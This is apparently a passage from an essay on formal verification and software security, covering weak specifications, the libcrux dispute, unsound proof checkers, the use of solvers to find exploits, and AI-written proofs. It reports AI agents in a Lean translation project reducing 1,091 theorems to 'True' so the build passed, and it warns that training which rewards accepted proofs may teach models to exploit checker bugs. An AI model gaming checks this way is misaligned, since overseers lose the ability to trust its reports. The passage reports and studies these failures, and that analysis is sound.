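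Some bad specifications are easy to notice. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build verified software, reports an audit that found two specifications that no program could satisfy together. Anyone who tries to prove a program correct against both will fail and look for the reason. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice because the proof succeeds. One way to find weak specifications, which *MutDafny* develops, is to add small errors to a verified program and check whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification probably needs tightening.

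Using AI to write formal statements doesn't remove the risk that they misstate what was intended. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well-formed, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original mathematics.

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who replied to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, expects specifications to become less of a problem as proofs cover larger systems. If a single proof covers two components working together, a mistake in either component's specification tends to make the proof fail, so people mainly need to worry about the outermost specification. The essay is less hopeful about existing software, because much of what that software is supposed to do is recorded only in old emails and bug reports, if at all.

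Both may be right about different tasks. It's hard to write down everything a word processor should do, but much easier to specify that no program in a sandbox can write to a file outside it. Many security properties are easier to specify for the same reason: they only rule out what must never happen.

Writing a specification can also be useful in itself. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a campaign to verify the code shipped with the programming language Rust has found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but has found missing safety annotations and documentation that misdescribed what functions do. The functions it covered may already have been free of memory flaws, but nobody could be sure of that before the verification.

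### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen's cryptographic library libcrux, which the company promoted as formally verified, had several of these gaps. In February 2026, Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code, described vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*. In one of the related libraries, hpke-rs, a 32-bit counter could wrap round to zero. The library would then reuse numbers that must be different for every message, which lets an attacker forge messages when one common cipher is used.

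Replying for Cryspen, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) argued in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that verifying parts of a library never meant that the whole library was free of bugs, and that bugs tend to turn up in the unverified parts. An older library, HACL*, supported this. Firefox and Linux use code generated from its 245,000 lines of verified source. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux.

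Symbolic Software took this as an invitation. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and one in a proof. (CE Labs is a company that Cryspen spun off in June 2026, and Symbolic Software's posts now use that name for the maker of libcrux.)

One of the specification errors can be checked by hand. A program can round a division by N to the nearest whole number by adding N/2, dividing, and dropping the remainder. ML-KEM's decompression step divides by 2^d, where d depends on the data, so the specification should have added half of 2^d. Instead it added 1,664, which is the right number for the compression step, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1, decompressing 0 should give 0, but the specification gave (0 + 1,664)/2 = 832.

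The program itself used the correct number, so this error did not give attackers a way in. But correct code can't match a wrong specification, so the full proof would have failed if anyone had run it. According to Symbolic Software, the default build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. The erroneous proof, which relied on a claim that numbers up to 4,095 fit into a single bit, had gone unnoticed for the same reason, although Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code had to pass verification again before the company accepted it, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned on the full check.

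Symbolic Software isn't neutral, as it has since released a competitor to hpke-rs, but it identifies the lines of code and settings at fault, so others can check its claims. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), which came out of the dispute, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

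None of the thirteen involved code that failed despite a proof checked against the right specification. The case is therefore little evidence against what proofs can do, but it shows that users can't rely on the word "verified" alone. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, and reports that the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically. Users who overestimate what a proof covers may test the rest of the library less carefully, which would help attackers.

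### Chips, clocks and people

Like the specification, the model of the machine can be wrong. CompCert's model of PowerPC chips didn't limit the size of a number inside an instruction, although real instructions have limited space. One of the libcrux errors was a false description of how a processor instruction multiplies, which invalidated the proofs that relied on it. Real hardware can also fail in ways that few models include. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring cells that it isn't allowed to access.

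A proof can also leave open side channels, which leak information through something other than a program's output, such as its running time. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret password of eight lower-case letters, one letter at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. It could be proved to answer "yes" only to the right password. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with more correct letters at the start, so an attacker who can time the responses precisely can work out the letters one by one. That takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, while trying every possible password would take about 209 billion.

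The seL4 proofs do not cover timing. Cryspen offers no formal guarantees against side channels for the compiled version of libcrux, because a compiler may turn code that always takes the same time into code that doesn't. Proofs can still rule out some timing leaks. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an implementation written in assembly language, so no compiler can introduce timing differences, with proofs that it gives the right results and protects against timing attacks.

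A proof seems less able to stop an attacker from deceiving people. The HACMS engineers assumed that an authorised user could issue any command, even one that crashed the aircraft, because they didn't want to decide in advance what a legitimate operator might need to do. Cofer and colleagues admit that there is no straightforward protection against an attacker who takes over such a user's identity. Someone who tricks the operator into revealing the right credentials can send commands that the drone will obey, as its specification requires. Proofs can't prevent radio jamming for a similar reason. Engineers can prove that the drone will reject commands from strangers, but not that its owner's commands will arrive.

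### Errors in the checker

A proof checker or solver is sound if it never accepts a false claim. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* describes using an AI model to attack five tools in 2026, and reports confirmed soundness bugs in z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, but none in ACL2. Many other verification tools rely on z3, an SMT solver. Rocq checks the proofs of CompCert and Claude's no-crash proofs, and Kani and Verus verify Rust programs. The essay gives no details of the bugs, so it is hard to tell how serious they were.

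*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, again including z3. The faulty solvers sometimes reported that a formula had no solution when it had one. If that happened while checking the excerpt function, the solver would wrongly report that no request that passed the check could read outside the message, and the developers would ship the flaw with a certificate.

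A soundness bug in a proof checker leaves a verified program vulnerable only if the program contains a real flaw and its supposed proof depends on the bug. This should rarely happen by accident. It could happen more often when AI writes the proofs, because training that rewards a model for every accepted proof may teach it to exploit these bugs.

Philipp's remedy is to verify the proof checkers themselves. AI agents wrote a reference checker with a soundness proof in Isabelle, and then a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. Both checkers accepted all 15,662 proofs in one set of tests. A false proof now has to get past both checkers, which is much less likely if their mistakes are unrelated. But the fast checker's specifications copy the Isabelle definitions line by line, so a mistake in those definitions would affect both. Philipp's agents can't alter the specifications once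 an independent review has approved them, so the quality of that review is very important.

### One layer among several?

*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* makes the much bolder claim that defenders don't need to list all possible attacks, because proving almost any specification rules out one of the worst kinds, in which an attacker gets a system to run code of the attacker's choice. Suppose an online service adds positive numbers, and the only thing proved about it is that its answers are always positive. An attacker who could run any code on the service could make it answer zero. The proof shows that it never answers zero, so no attacker can run any code they like on it, even though the specification doesn't mention attacks.

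This argument is good and shows why even modest proofs can be valuable. But it holds only if the proof covers the whole service down to the machine, so it doesn't apply to the flaw in Lean's runtime. It also doesn't rule out attacks that stop short of running code. For example, a faulty service could send out somebody's password, encoded as a positive number, without violating its specification.

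Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, is more cautious and treats verification as one of several imperfect layers of defence. A module may have no gaps between its code and its specification, but the system around it will still have other kinds of gaps. Both libcrux and HACMS fit this description. In HACMS, the proofs worked alongside encryption and a careful division of the software. Unlike most other layers, though, a sound proof of the right property keeps its value against any attacker who has to work within its assumptions. Monitoring and patching make an attack less likely to succeed, but a more capable attacker can reduce that advantage.

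Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular testing library Hypothesis, is more sceptical. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and points out a difficult gap at each step. In his view, proving that an AI system is safe according to some model of the world only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model is accurate.

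Most of his talk is about AI systems and their effects on the world, and he is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software. His objection still applies to software to some extent, because a proof moves the problem from the code to the specification and the trusted base. Whether this helps depends on how hard those are to get right. One proposal he criticises would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, and nobody knows enough biology to write that specification. By contrast, the rule that the excerpt function must never read outside the message took one line to write.

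## Can verification tools be used to find ways into software?

Yes, some can. To prove that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, a solver searches for one, and if one exists, the search will often find it. An attacker could run the same search on somebody else's program.

### One question, two possible answers

The first repair to the excerpt function rejects a request if start + count > length, and it fails on machines whose 32-bit numbers wrap round to 0. To test it on the message HELLO, we can ask an SMT solver for whole numbers start, count and i, each between 0 and 2^32 − 1, that satisfy three conditions:

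- (start + count) mod 2^32 ≤ 5, so the request passes the check
- i < count, so the loop gets as far as step i
- (start + i) mod 2^32 ≥ 5, so step i reads a position outside the message

("Mod 2^32" means the sum wraps round.) The solver will return a request that leaks memory, such as start = 4,294,967,295, count = 2 and i = 0.

The better repair rejects a request if count > length, and then if start > length − count. The first condition becomes count ≤ 5 and start ≤ 5 − count. Then start + i is at most start + count − 1, which is at most 4, so the third condition can't hold. The solver finds no solution, which amounts to a proof for messages of this length.

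Defenders and attackers ask almost the same question, though defenders hope for the second answer and attackers for the first. Hiding the solver's counterexamples wouldn't help much. Suppose the solver only answered "safe" or "not safe". A user could ask whether the first repair is safe whenever the first bit of start is 0. If it is, every dangerous request has a 1 there. If it isn't, at least one has a 0. Either way, the user can fix that bit and move on to the next. Start and count have 32 bits each, so 64 questions are enough to find a complete dangerous request. Anyone with a tool that reliably certifies safe programs can therefore use it to find inputs that break unsafe ones.

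Most proof attempts are messier than this. With an interactive prover, a failed proof is just an unfinished one. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that even when an automated proof fails, the error message often doesn't show whether the fault is in the code, an overly strict specification or the proof strategy. AI agents have the same trouble. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, Category Labs, the company behind the Monad blockchain, reports that agents would spend days trying to prove a false statement, often going in circles, and then find a counterexample at once when asked for one.

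A counterexample may also be useless, because it is only a counterexample to a model of the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark whose developers asked Claude for a formal model of part of etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced a model from a well-known research paper, which had little to do with etcd's code. The specifications that leading AI models wrote for the benchmark had almost perfect syntax but scored only about 46% on agreement with the real code. An attack found in such a model might not work on the real program. Many genuine memory errors also only crash the program, so an attacker who wants control of the machine still has work to do.

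These problems are less serious for an attacker than for a defender, though. Keles observes that verification covers all inputs, while testing covers only particular ones, so a bug report is much easier to check than a proof of correctness. An attacker can test a suspected counterexample on their own copy of the software. If the solver is unsound or the model is wrong, the attacker loses a little time, while a defender relying on the same solver or model may ship a vulnerable program certified as correct.

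### Attacks on protocols

Researchers have used formal tools to find real attacks on security protocols since the 1990s. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, such as those a bank's website and a customer's browser use to agree on an encryption key. A protocol analyser such as Tamarin models an attacker who can read, block, alter and replay any message on the network but cannot break the encryption. The user states a property, such as "if the server identifies the other party as Alice, then Alice took part", and the tool searches for a sequence of messages that violates it. Any sequence it finds is a step-by-step description of an attack.

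In 1996, the computer scientist Gavin Lowe showed that a model checker could find an attack of this kind on a login protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had published in 1978. The protocol is only a few messages long, and experts had studied it for years.

The attack on the draft of TLS 1.3 was harder to spot. Cas Cremers and three colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, together with a planned feature that would let a client prove its identity later in the connection. They found that an attacker could impersonate a client by combining this feature with the shortcut TLS offers for resuming an earlier connection. They told the working group writing the standard, and the group changed the design long before it published the final version in 2018.

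Payment cards are a less comfortable case, because EMV, the standard for chip and contactless cards, was already in use. When David Basin, Ralf Sasse and Jorge Toro-Pozo published their study of it in 2021, more than nine billion cards relied on it, and its documentation ran to over 2,000 pages. Using a Tamarin model, they found two serious attacks. With the first, a thief could use somebody else's Visa contactless card for purchases large enough to require a PIN, without knowing the PIN. The team demonstrated this on real payment terminals. With the second, a thief could get a terminal to accept an offline payment and leave with the goods before the bank refused it. The team didn't try this on real terminals, for ethical reasons.

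A criminal with the same model could have found the same attacks and told nobody. But Basin's team also proposed changes to the terminals that would work with existing cards. They then used the model for something a criminal would have no use for, proving in Tamarin that the changes stop both attacks and any others that violate the same properties.

Criminals are known to have exploited a different flaw in EMV, which Cambridge researchers found without a proof tool and published in 2010. It also let a thief use a stolen card without its PIN, and a French gang later used it to steal about €600,000. This suggests that criminals read security research, so publishing an attack before the flaw is fixed can be dangerous whichever method found it. We can't tell from this case whether any intelligence agency has used a protocol analyser to look for attacks, and an agency that had would have good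 reason to keep it secret.

### Running a program on letters

Symbolic execution, which the computer scientist James King described in 1976, applies a similar idea to code. The tool runs a program on letters that stand for any number, instead of on particular numbers. Whenever the program reaches a choice, the tool follows both branches and records the condition for each.

With the first repair, the excerpt function has two branches: it returns an error if start + count > length, and otherwise starts reading. The tool then uses a solver to check whether any values that lead down the second branch also cause a read outside the message. If so, the solver supplies them.

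The number of paths through a program limits symbolic execution. Thirty independent two-way choices in a row produce 2^30 paths, more than a billion, and real programs contain far more than thirty choices. Loops add more paths with each iteration. Symbolic execution therefore usually covers only part of a large program, which makes it much better at finding flaws than at proving that there are none.

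In 2008, researchers at Stanford used a tool called KLEE on the basic commands that come with most Linux systems and found ten bugs, including three that people had missed for more than 15 years. In 2011, a team at Carnegie Mellon University used a solver to look for inputs that would let an attacker take control of a program, not just crash it. Across 14 open-source programs, their system produced 16 working exploits, two of which used flaws that nobody had reported before.

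DARPA built its Cyber Grand Challenge around these ideas. In the final, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computers attacked each other's software and defended their own with no human help. They had to find flaws, demonstrate them with working attacks and write patches. A system called Mayhem, from a company founded by members of the Carnegie Mellon team, won the $2 million prize. It then entered the hacking contest for human teams at DEF CON and came last.

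Another finalist, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, measured how much symbolic execution contributed. The team tested its methods on 126 programs from the qualifying round, each with at least one deliberate flaw.

| Method | Programs in which it found a flaw |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| Fuzzing alone | 68 |
| Fuzzing, with symbolic execution when the fuzzer got stuck | 77 |

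The solver helped when a program accepted only a very specific input, which a fuzzer was unlikely to guess. Adding it raised the total by nine, or about 13%. DARPA had commissioned these programs for the contest, and they ran on a simplified operating system, so the proportions could be quite different for ordinary software.

### Proving that a bug is there

Most people who use formal logic want to show that software has no bugs. Peter O'Hearn, a computer scientist then at Facebook, proposed a logic to prove that bugs exist, called incorrectness logic, in a paper presented in 2020.

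In Tony Hoare's older logic, a proof establishes that if a program starts in a state satisfying P, every state it can end in satisfies Q. Q may also include states that the program never reaches. This is safe for proving correctness, because if Q contains no errors, the program has none. But an error in Q might be a false alarm, because the program might never reach that state.

Incorrectness logic reverses the requirement. A proof establishes that the program can reach every state satisfying Q from some state satisfying P, so if Q describes an error, the program can produce that error. Q may leave out other states that the program can reach.

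For the original excerpt function, which has no check, P could be "the message has length 5" and Q could be "the function has read outside the message, start is 0 and count is at least 6". Every state that fits Q can happen, so the proof succeeds and the bug is certain. Q leaves out requests with start 3, some of which are also dangerous, but the proof doesn't have to cover every dangerous request. An analyser based on this logic can therefore drop paths when there are too many to follow and still report only real errors, provided that its model of the program is right.

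O'Hearn and several colleagues later built a tool on these principles and used it to find 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, the library that secures much of the web's traffic. OpenSSL's developers fixed them. The researchers wanted to avoid false alarms, which lead developers to ignore a tool's reports. A list of bugs without false alarms would also be useful to an attacker, although an attacker can rule out false alarms by trying each reported bug, as with any counterexample.

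### What Claude found while writing proofs

The October 2026 project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem is much larger than any of these. It started from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each OSS-Fuzz test is a small program that runs part of a library on the fuzzer's inputs. According to EconoTimes, the researchers turned each test's expected outcome into the no-crash property that Claude then proved. The property also rules out failed assertions, which are checks that the developers wrote into the code.

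This greatly increases coverage. A fuzzer might try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs under the proofs' 64 MB limit has more than 150 million digits. It also avoids part of the problem of writing specifications, because the developers had already decided what to test and what counted as failure.

Claude wrote the proofs for all 123 libraries within a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their total length in its title, while Keles speaks of a billion lines. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a binary with 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

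OpenNET adds that Claude identified hundreds of errors that fuzzing on Google's machines had missed, and prepared fixes for them. They included logic errors and memory flaws, such as a buffer overflow (where a program writes past the end of the space it has reserved) in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. A criminal group running the same project would have found many flaws in widely used software, though probably only some would have been useful for a break-in.

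The project also included more ambitious proofs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows the rules of CPython, the standard version. On more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, the interpreter and CPython agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

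The no-crash proofs are limited to RISC-V and a single thread, and they also assume a fixed memory budget and a program with all its libraries built into one file. Leip notes that most people instead link to glibc, a different version of the standard C library, when the program starts. Glibc's code can be much more complex. The function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V build of musl, the C library in the study, but 316 in the version that glibc selected for Leip's x86 processor.

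The restriction to RISC-V affects attackers and defenders differently. If the source code is missing a check, the flaw will usually be present on any chip that runs the program. So a flaw found while attempting a proof on RISC-V may well be usable on an ordinary laptop, but completing the proof doesn't establish that the laptop is safe.

Anthropic published only some of the results. EconoTimes lists proofs for programs that needed no changes, specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, and parts of the trusted base. The list omits proofs for programs that Claude had to patch. Holding those back would make sense, because an attacker could find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the original. Publishing the specifications for unproved programs carries a smaller risk. Attackers can see which programs Claude failed to prove, but a proof can fail because a program is complicated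 rather than flawed, and the fuzz tests behind the specifications were already public.

### Would an attacker bother?

AI models can find bugs by reading code, so a proof project that finds hundreds of bugs may not have needed the proofs to find them. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes how Claude found a flaw in Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF files, after fuzzing and manual analysis had failed. Claude read the history of changes to the code, found the flaw and checked whether there was a similar one elsewhere. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, it wrote a demonstration to show that a flaw was real. None of this needed a proof, and the misuse risk from a verification tool depends on how much it adds to these methods.

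A proof has to cover every case, while an attacker can stop at the first failure. In the small version of the excerpt example, the first repair fails on 555 of the 2,304 combinations, so someone guessing at random needs about four tries on average to find a failure. Certifying the better repair by model checking requires checking all 2,304. An attacker has no reason to use a verification tool for a flaw this common, but a solver is a big help with the full 32-bit version, where random guesses almost never hit the flaw.

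A completed proof is even less useful to an attacker. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes AI agents that proved key security properties of the code behind Signal, in about 6.5 million lines of Lean. An attacker who had funded that work would not have gained a flaw to exploit. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, so a determined attacker might look for mistakes there next.

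The cost of a whole proof may not deter attackers, because Category Labs' experience suggests that they don't need to attempt one. The company gave AI models old versions of its designs and code, which contained bugs it had since discovered, and compared ordinary review with formal methods. One bug involved the reserve that Monad's users keep to pay transaction fees. Changes to the reserve were mistimed, so the network could accept a transaction whose sender couldn't pay the fee.

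| Model and date | Ordinary review | With a formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Missed the bug | Found it while attempting a proof |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | Missed it and reported false ones | Found it by reading an old proof of another design |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Found it | No trial |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Found it | No trial |

By June, a newer Claude model no longer needed the proof to find this bug. But it repeatedly missed another one, which had crashed a computer on Monad's test network. Category Labs then gave it a formal specification of the faulty function and asked it to sketch a proof. Claude's proof was bogus, but when the company asked it to look for a counterexample to the specification instead, it found the bug.

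In that trial the specification helped, and nobody had to finish a proof. Category Labs says that specifications are much quicker to write than proofs, which often take AI agents days. An attacker could therefore write a specification, ask for a counterexample and skip the proof. Formalising code is also getting easier. Tolmach and Klaus mention that Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise some of the company's code, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

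Category Labs considers its sample too small for firm conclusions. The company also already knew about the bugs, in several cases because of its formal work, so the trials couldn't measure how often ordinary review finds something that formal methods miss. Ordinary review did well at least once. Given an early design document, Claude Opus 4.8 missed a simple bug but found a different and perhaps subtler one without attempting a proof. Category Labs' engineers also knew what the software was supposed to do, an advantage that most attackers lack.

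However, outsiders can often guess what a program should do. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an AI agent that reads a program's comments and function names, infers a property that ought to hold, and tests it on many automatically generated inputs. For example, the agent inferred that a function in the popular NumPy library should return only positive numbers, and found cases where it returned negative ones. The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 packages. The researchers checked 50 of these and judged 56% valid. Among the reports that the AI ranked highest, they judged 86% valid.

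Some of the guesses were wrong. The agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendars. But this was in 2025, when models were far weaker than today's, and the agent needed neither a solver nor a proof.

More elaborate methods don't always do better. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which violate unstated rules for how software should behave but usually don't crash it. The simplest methods worked best. This seems to conflict with Category Labs' results, but it had precise specifications for an unusually intricate system, which its engineers had been building up since 2025. A formal specification probably helps most when ordinary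 review has failed and somebody understands the target well enough to write down what it should do.

If verification tools can be used to find ways into software, well-funded attackers have the most to gain when they target software that others have already examined closely, such as encryption protocols, operating-system kernels and blockchains. A ransomware gang attacking a clinic that hasn't installed last year's updates has much easier options.

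### How far does the fuzzing precedent go?

Fuzzing is a precedent for a tool that helps both attackers and defenders. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random input could crash between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix programs they tested. Anyone could repeat the experiment, and attackers learned to look for vulnerabilities this way.

Developers gained as well. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that exposed the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. The flaw was very similar to the missing check in the excerpt function. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed, and by August 2023 it had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. An attacker who runs an ordinary fuzzer on one of those projects today mostly repeats work that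 Google's computers have already done.

Verification tools share some of the features that made fuzzing useful to defenders. Developers can run them before releasing a program, when attackers don't yet have it. They also know what the program should do, which makes the specification easier to write. A counterexample, like a crashing input from a fuzzer, shows them what to fix. A sound proof about the program people actually run also holds against an attacker with more computers, while such an attacker may find bugs that a long run of fuzzing missed.

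But the precedent is weaker than it looks. Fuzzing became a mainstay of defence partly because Google paid to run it for thousands of volunteers who would not have run it themselves. Attackers could use fuzzers throughout the 26 years between Miller's paper and OSS-Fuzz, and nobody knows how many break-ins resulted. AI is spreading formal methods much faster, so defenders have less time to organise something similar. Finding flaws sooner also helps defenders only if they can install the fixes.

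The hundreds of bugs that Claude found in fuzzed libraries also show that a new tool can find flaws that an earlier one missed. OSS-Fuzz had removed many of the flaws that fuzzers find easily, but whoever first used a better method could find those that remained. In October 2026, the first to do so was a company that wrote patches. If nobody maintains a piece of software, a verification tool is only a better way to search it for flaws, because nobody will make the repairs needed to prove it correct.

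## Can verified software be installed before attackers gain the advantage?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows how better search tools can give attackers more usable flaws for a while, even if the tools eventually leave no flaws to find. The shift to verified software could also favour attackers at first. An attacker can use a new AI model on the day it becomes available, but a proof protects people only after somebody has written it and the proved program is running on their machines. Proofs used to take years to write, and it often still takes years to get people to install the program.

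### What a proof used to cost

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay from early 2026, describes how much work proofs took before AI could do much of it. The proof for CompCert took 6 person-years and the proof for seL4 took 20, although the seL4 team estimated that 8 might be enough.

seL4 is tiny by the standards of most software. To estimate the cost for larger programs, the essay puts together three findings from the little data that exists. Effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, and the length of the specification grows roughly in proportion to the code. So effort grows with the square of code size, and ten times the code takes a hundred times the effort. With seL4 as the reference, a program of n lines needs

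person-years = 20 × (n / 10,000)² / s

where s is the speed-up from AI. This gives the following numbers of person-years:

| Lines of code | No AI | Tenfold speed-up | Hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (seL4) | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 40 million (Linux) | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

The essay assumes that no project would get more than 7,500 person-years of work, based on a 2008 estimate of the effort needed to write the Linux kernel. By the formula, that is enough to verify about 194,000 lines of code without AI, 612,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. The essay rounds these down to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million. A hundredfold speed-up therefore lets the same people verify only ten times as much code. The essay describes a speed-up of 3 to 10 times as most plausible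 over the next few years, and advises most projects to stay well below 500,000 lines.

A plausible reason that the estimated effort grows with the square of the code's length is that every operation in a kernel has to preserve every rule that the rest of the kernel relies on. With 10 operations and 10 rules there are 100 things to prove, and with 100 of each there are 10,000. If that is the reason, the estimate is too pessimistic about software that engineers can divide into separate parts. Ten independent components of 10,000 lines each would take 10 × 20 = 200 person-years, plus the time needed to prove that they work together, instead of the 2,000 estimated for a single program of the same total length. The essay also takes its reference point from a single project and leaves out the work of writing specifications.

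### What later results have overtaken

The speed-up that the essay expected within a few years arrived within months. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. They also built their verification framework from scratch in that time. The formula predicts about 9 person-years for a kernel of that size. Two people working full time for 102 days put in a little over half a person-year, so the speed-up was about 16 times, or about 6 if we start from the more optimistic 8 person-years for seL4.

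Other comparisons give larger figures. *The Prover Is the Judge* estimates that a junior developer would have needed about six weeks to implement FrodoKEM and prove that the implementation has no run-time errors. The AI agents needed about six hours of human supervision. That is roughly a 40-fold reduction in human time, or 20-fold after counting time spent reviewing the work and preparing instructions for the agents, but it is only one comparison.

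The xv6 proof also weakens the essay's claim about concurrency. The essay says that the multi-core version of seL4 remained unverified because researchers lacked frameworks for reasoning about systems that do several things at once. The xv6 proof covers eight processor cores running at the same time, with interrupts, shared memory and sudden power cuts. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, which wasn't designed with verification in mind. But the proof doesn't show that programs will keep making progress, or that one program can't learn another's secrets. The two researchers were heavily involved throughout, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper.

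AlphaProof Code, Google DeepMind's system for writing specifications and proofs, applied the same approach to libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the results as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. One agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications. Other agents then wrote proofs for Lean to check against the approved specification. They proved properties including forward secrecy, which means that past messages stay secret even if a key leaks later.

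The AI wrote the 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal in four weeks. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, so the same number of lines would have taken 650 person-years at that rate. This comparison overstates the AI's speed-up, because proofs about machine code need many more small steps and nobody tried to keep these short. Even so, a tenfold speed-up now looks like a low estimate.

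Despite its size, the Signal result covers only a small command-line program linked with libsignal, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the proofs leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels. The agents found no new flaws in the code they checked. To test whether the system could detect insecure code, the researchers put two old Signal bugs back in, and the agents proved that both versions were insecure.

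Work on x86 processors has also moved quickly. Leip reports that the Zellic and V12 project began in mid-September 2026 and by 30 October had a proof covering everything that a small x86 program does under Linux, from launch to exit. This is harder than the RISC-V case because, before the program proper begins, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the RISC-V equivalent. The proof is a research preview that assumes the particular processor in the developers' test machine and allows the program to crash during start-up. But it shows that a small team can begin closing the gap between RISC-V and ordinary computers within weeks.

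Proofs about compiled code also avoid an obstacle described in the essay. According to the essay, old languages such as COBOL, which banks and governments still rely on, lack a precise mathematical meaning, and an attempt in the 1990s to define one covered only 40% of COBOL. Leip's approach instead needs a model of the processor, which can be used for programs in any language, although somebody still has to work out what the old program was supposed to do.

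None of these results tests the square law. xv6 is smaller than seL4, and the Anthropic and Theorem study verified its 123 libraries one at a time. If the law holds, verifying all of Linux would still take 320,000 person-years, even with a thousandfold speed-up. Swarat Chaudhuri, who worked on the Signal proofs, told reporters there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software, and Google described the method as computationally demanding.

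Faster proving also leaves people with more statements to check. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert used AI agents to translate CompCert's core and its proofs from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorems to the statement "True", which is trivial to prove and guarantees nothing, yet the code had compiled without errors. Other agents caught these changes by comparing each theorem with the original, but a new project has no original to compare with.

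### How quickly AI finds flaws

Attackers have gained from the same progress. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged too good at hacking to release widely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

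One of its discoveries was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD compared positions in a stream of data by subtracting one 32-bit number from another. An attacker could crash the machine remotely by choosing positions so far apart that the subtraction overflowed, as the addition did in the first repair of the excerpt function. Anthropic ran the search a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings.

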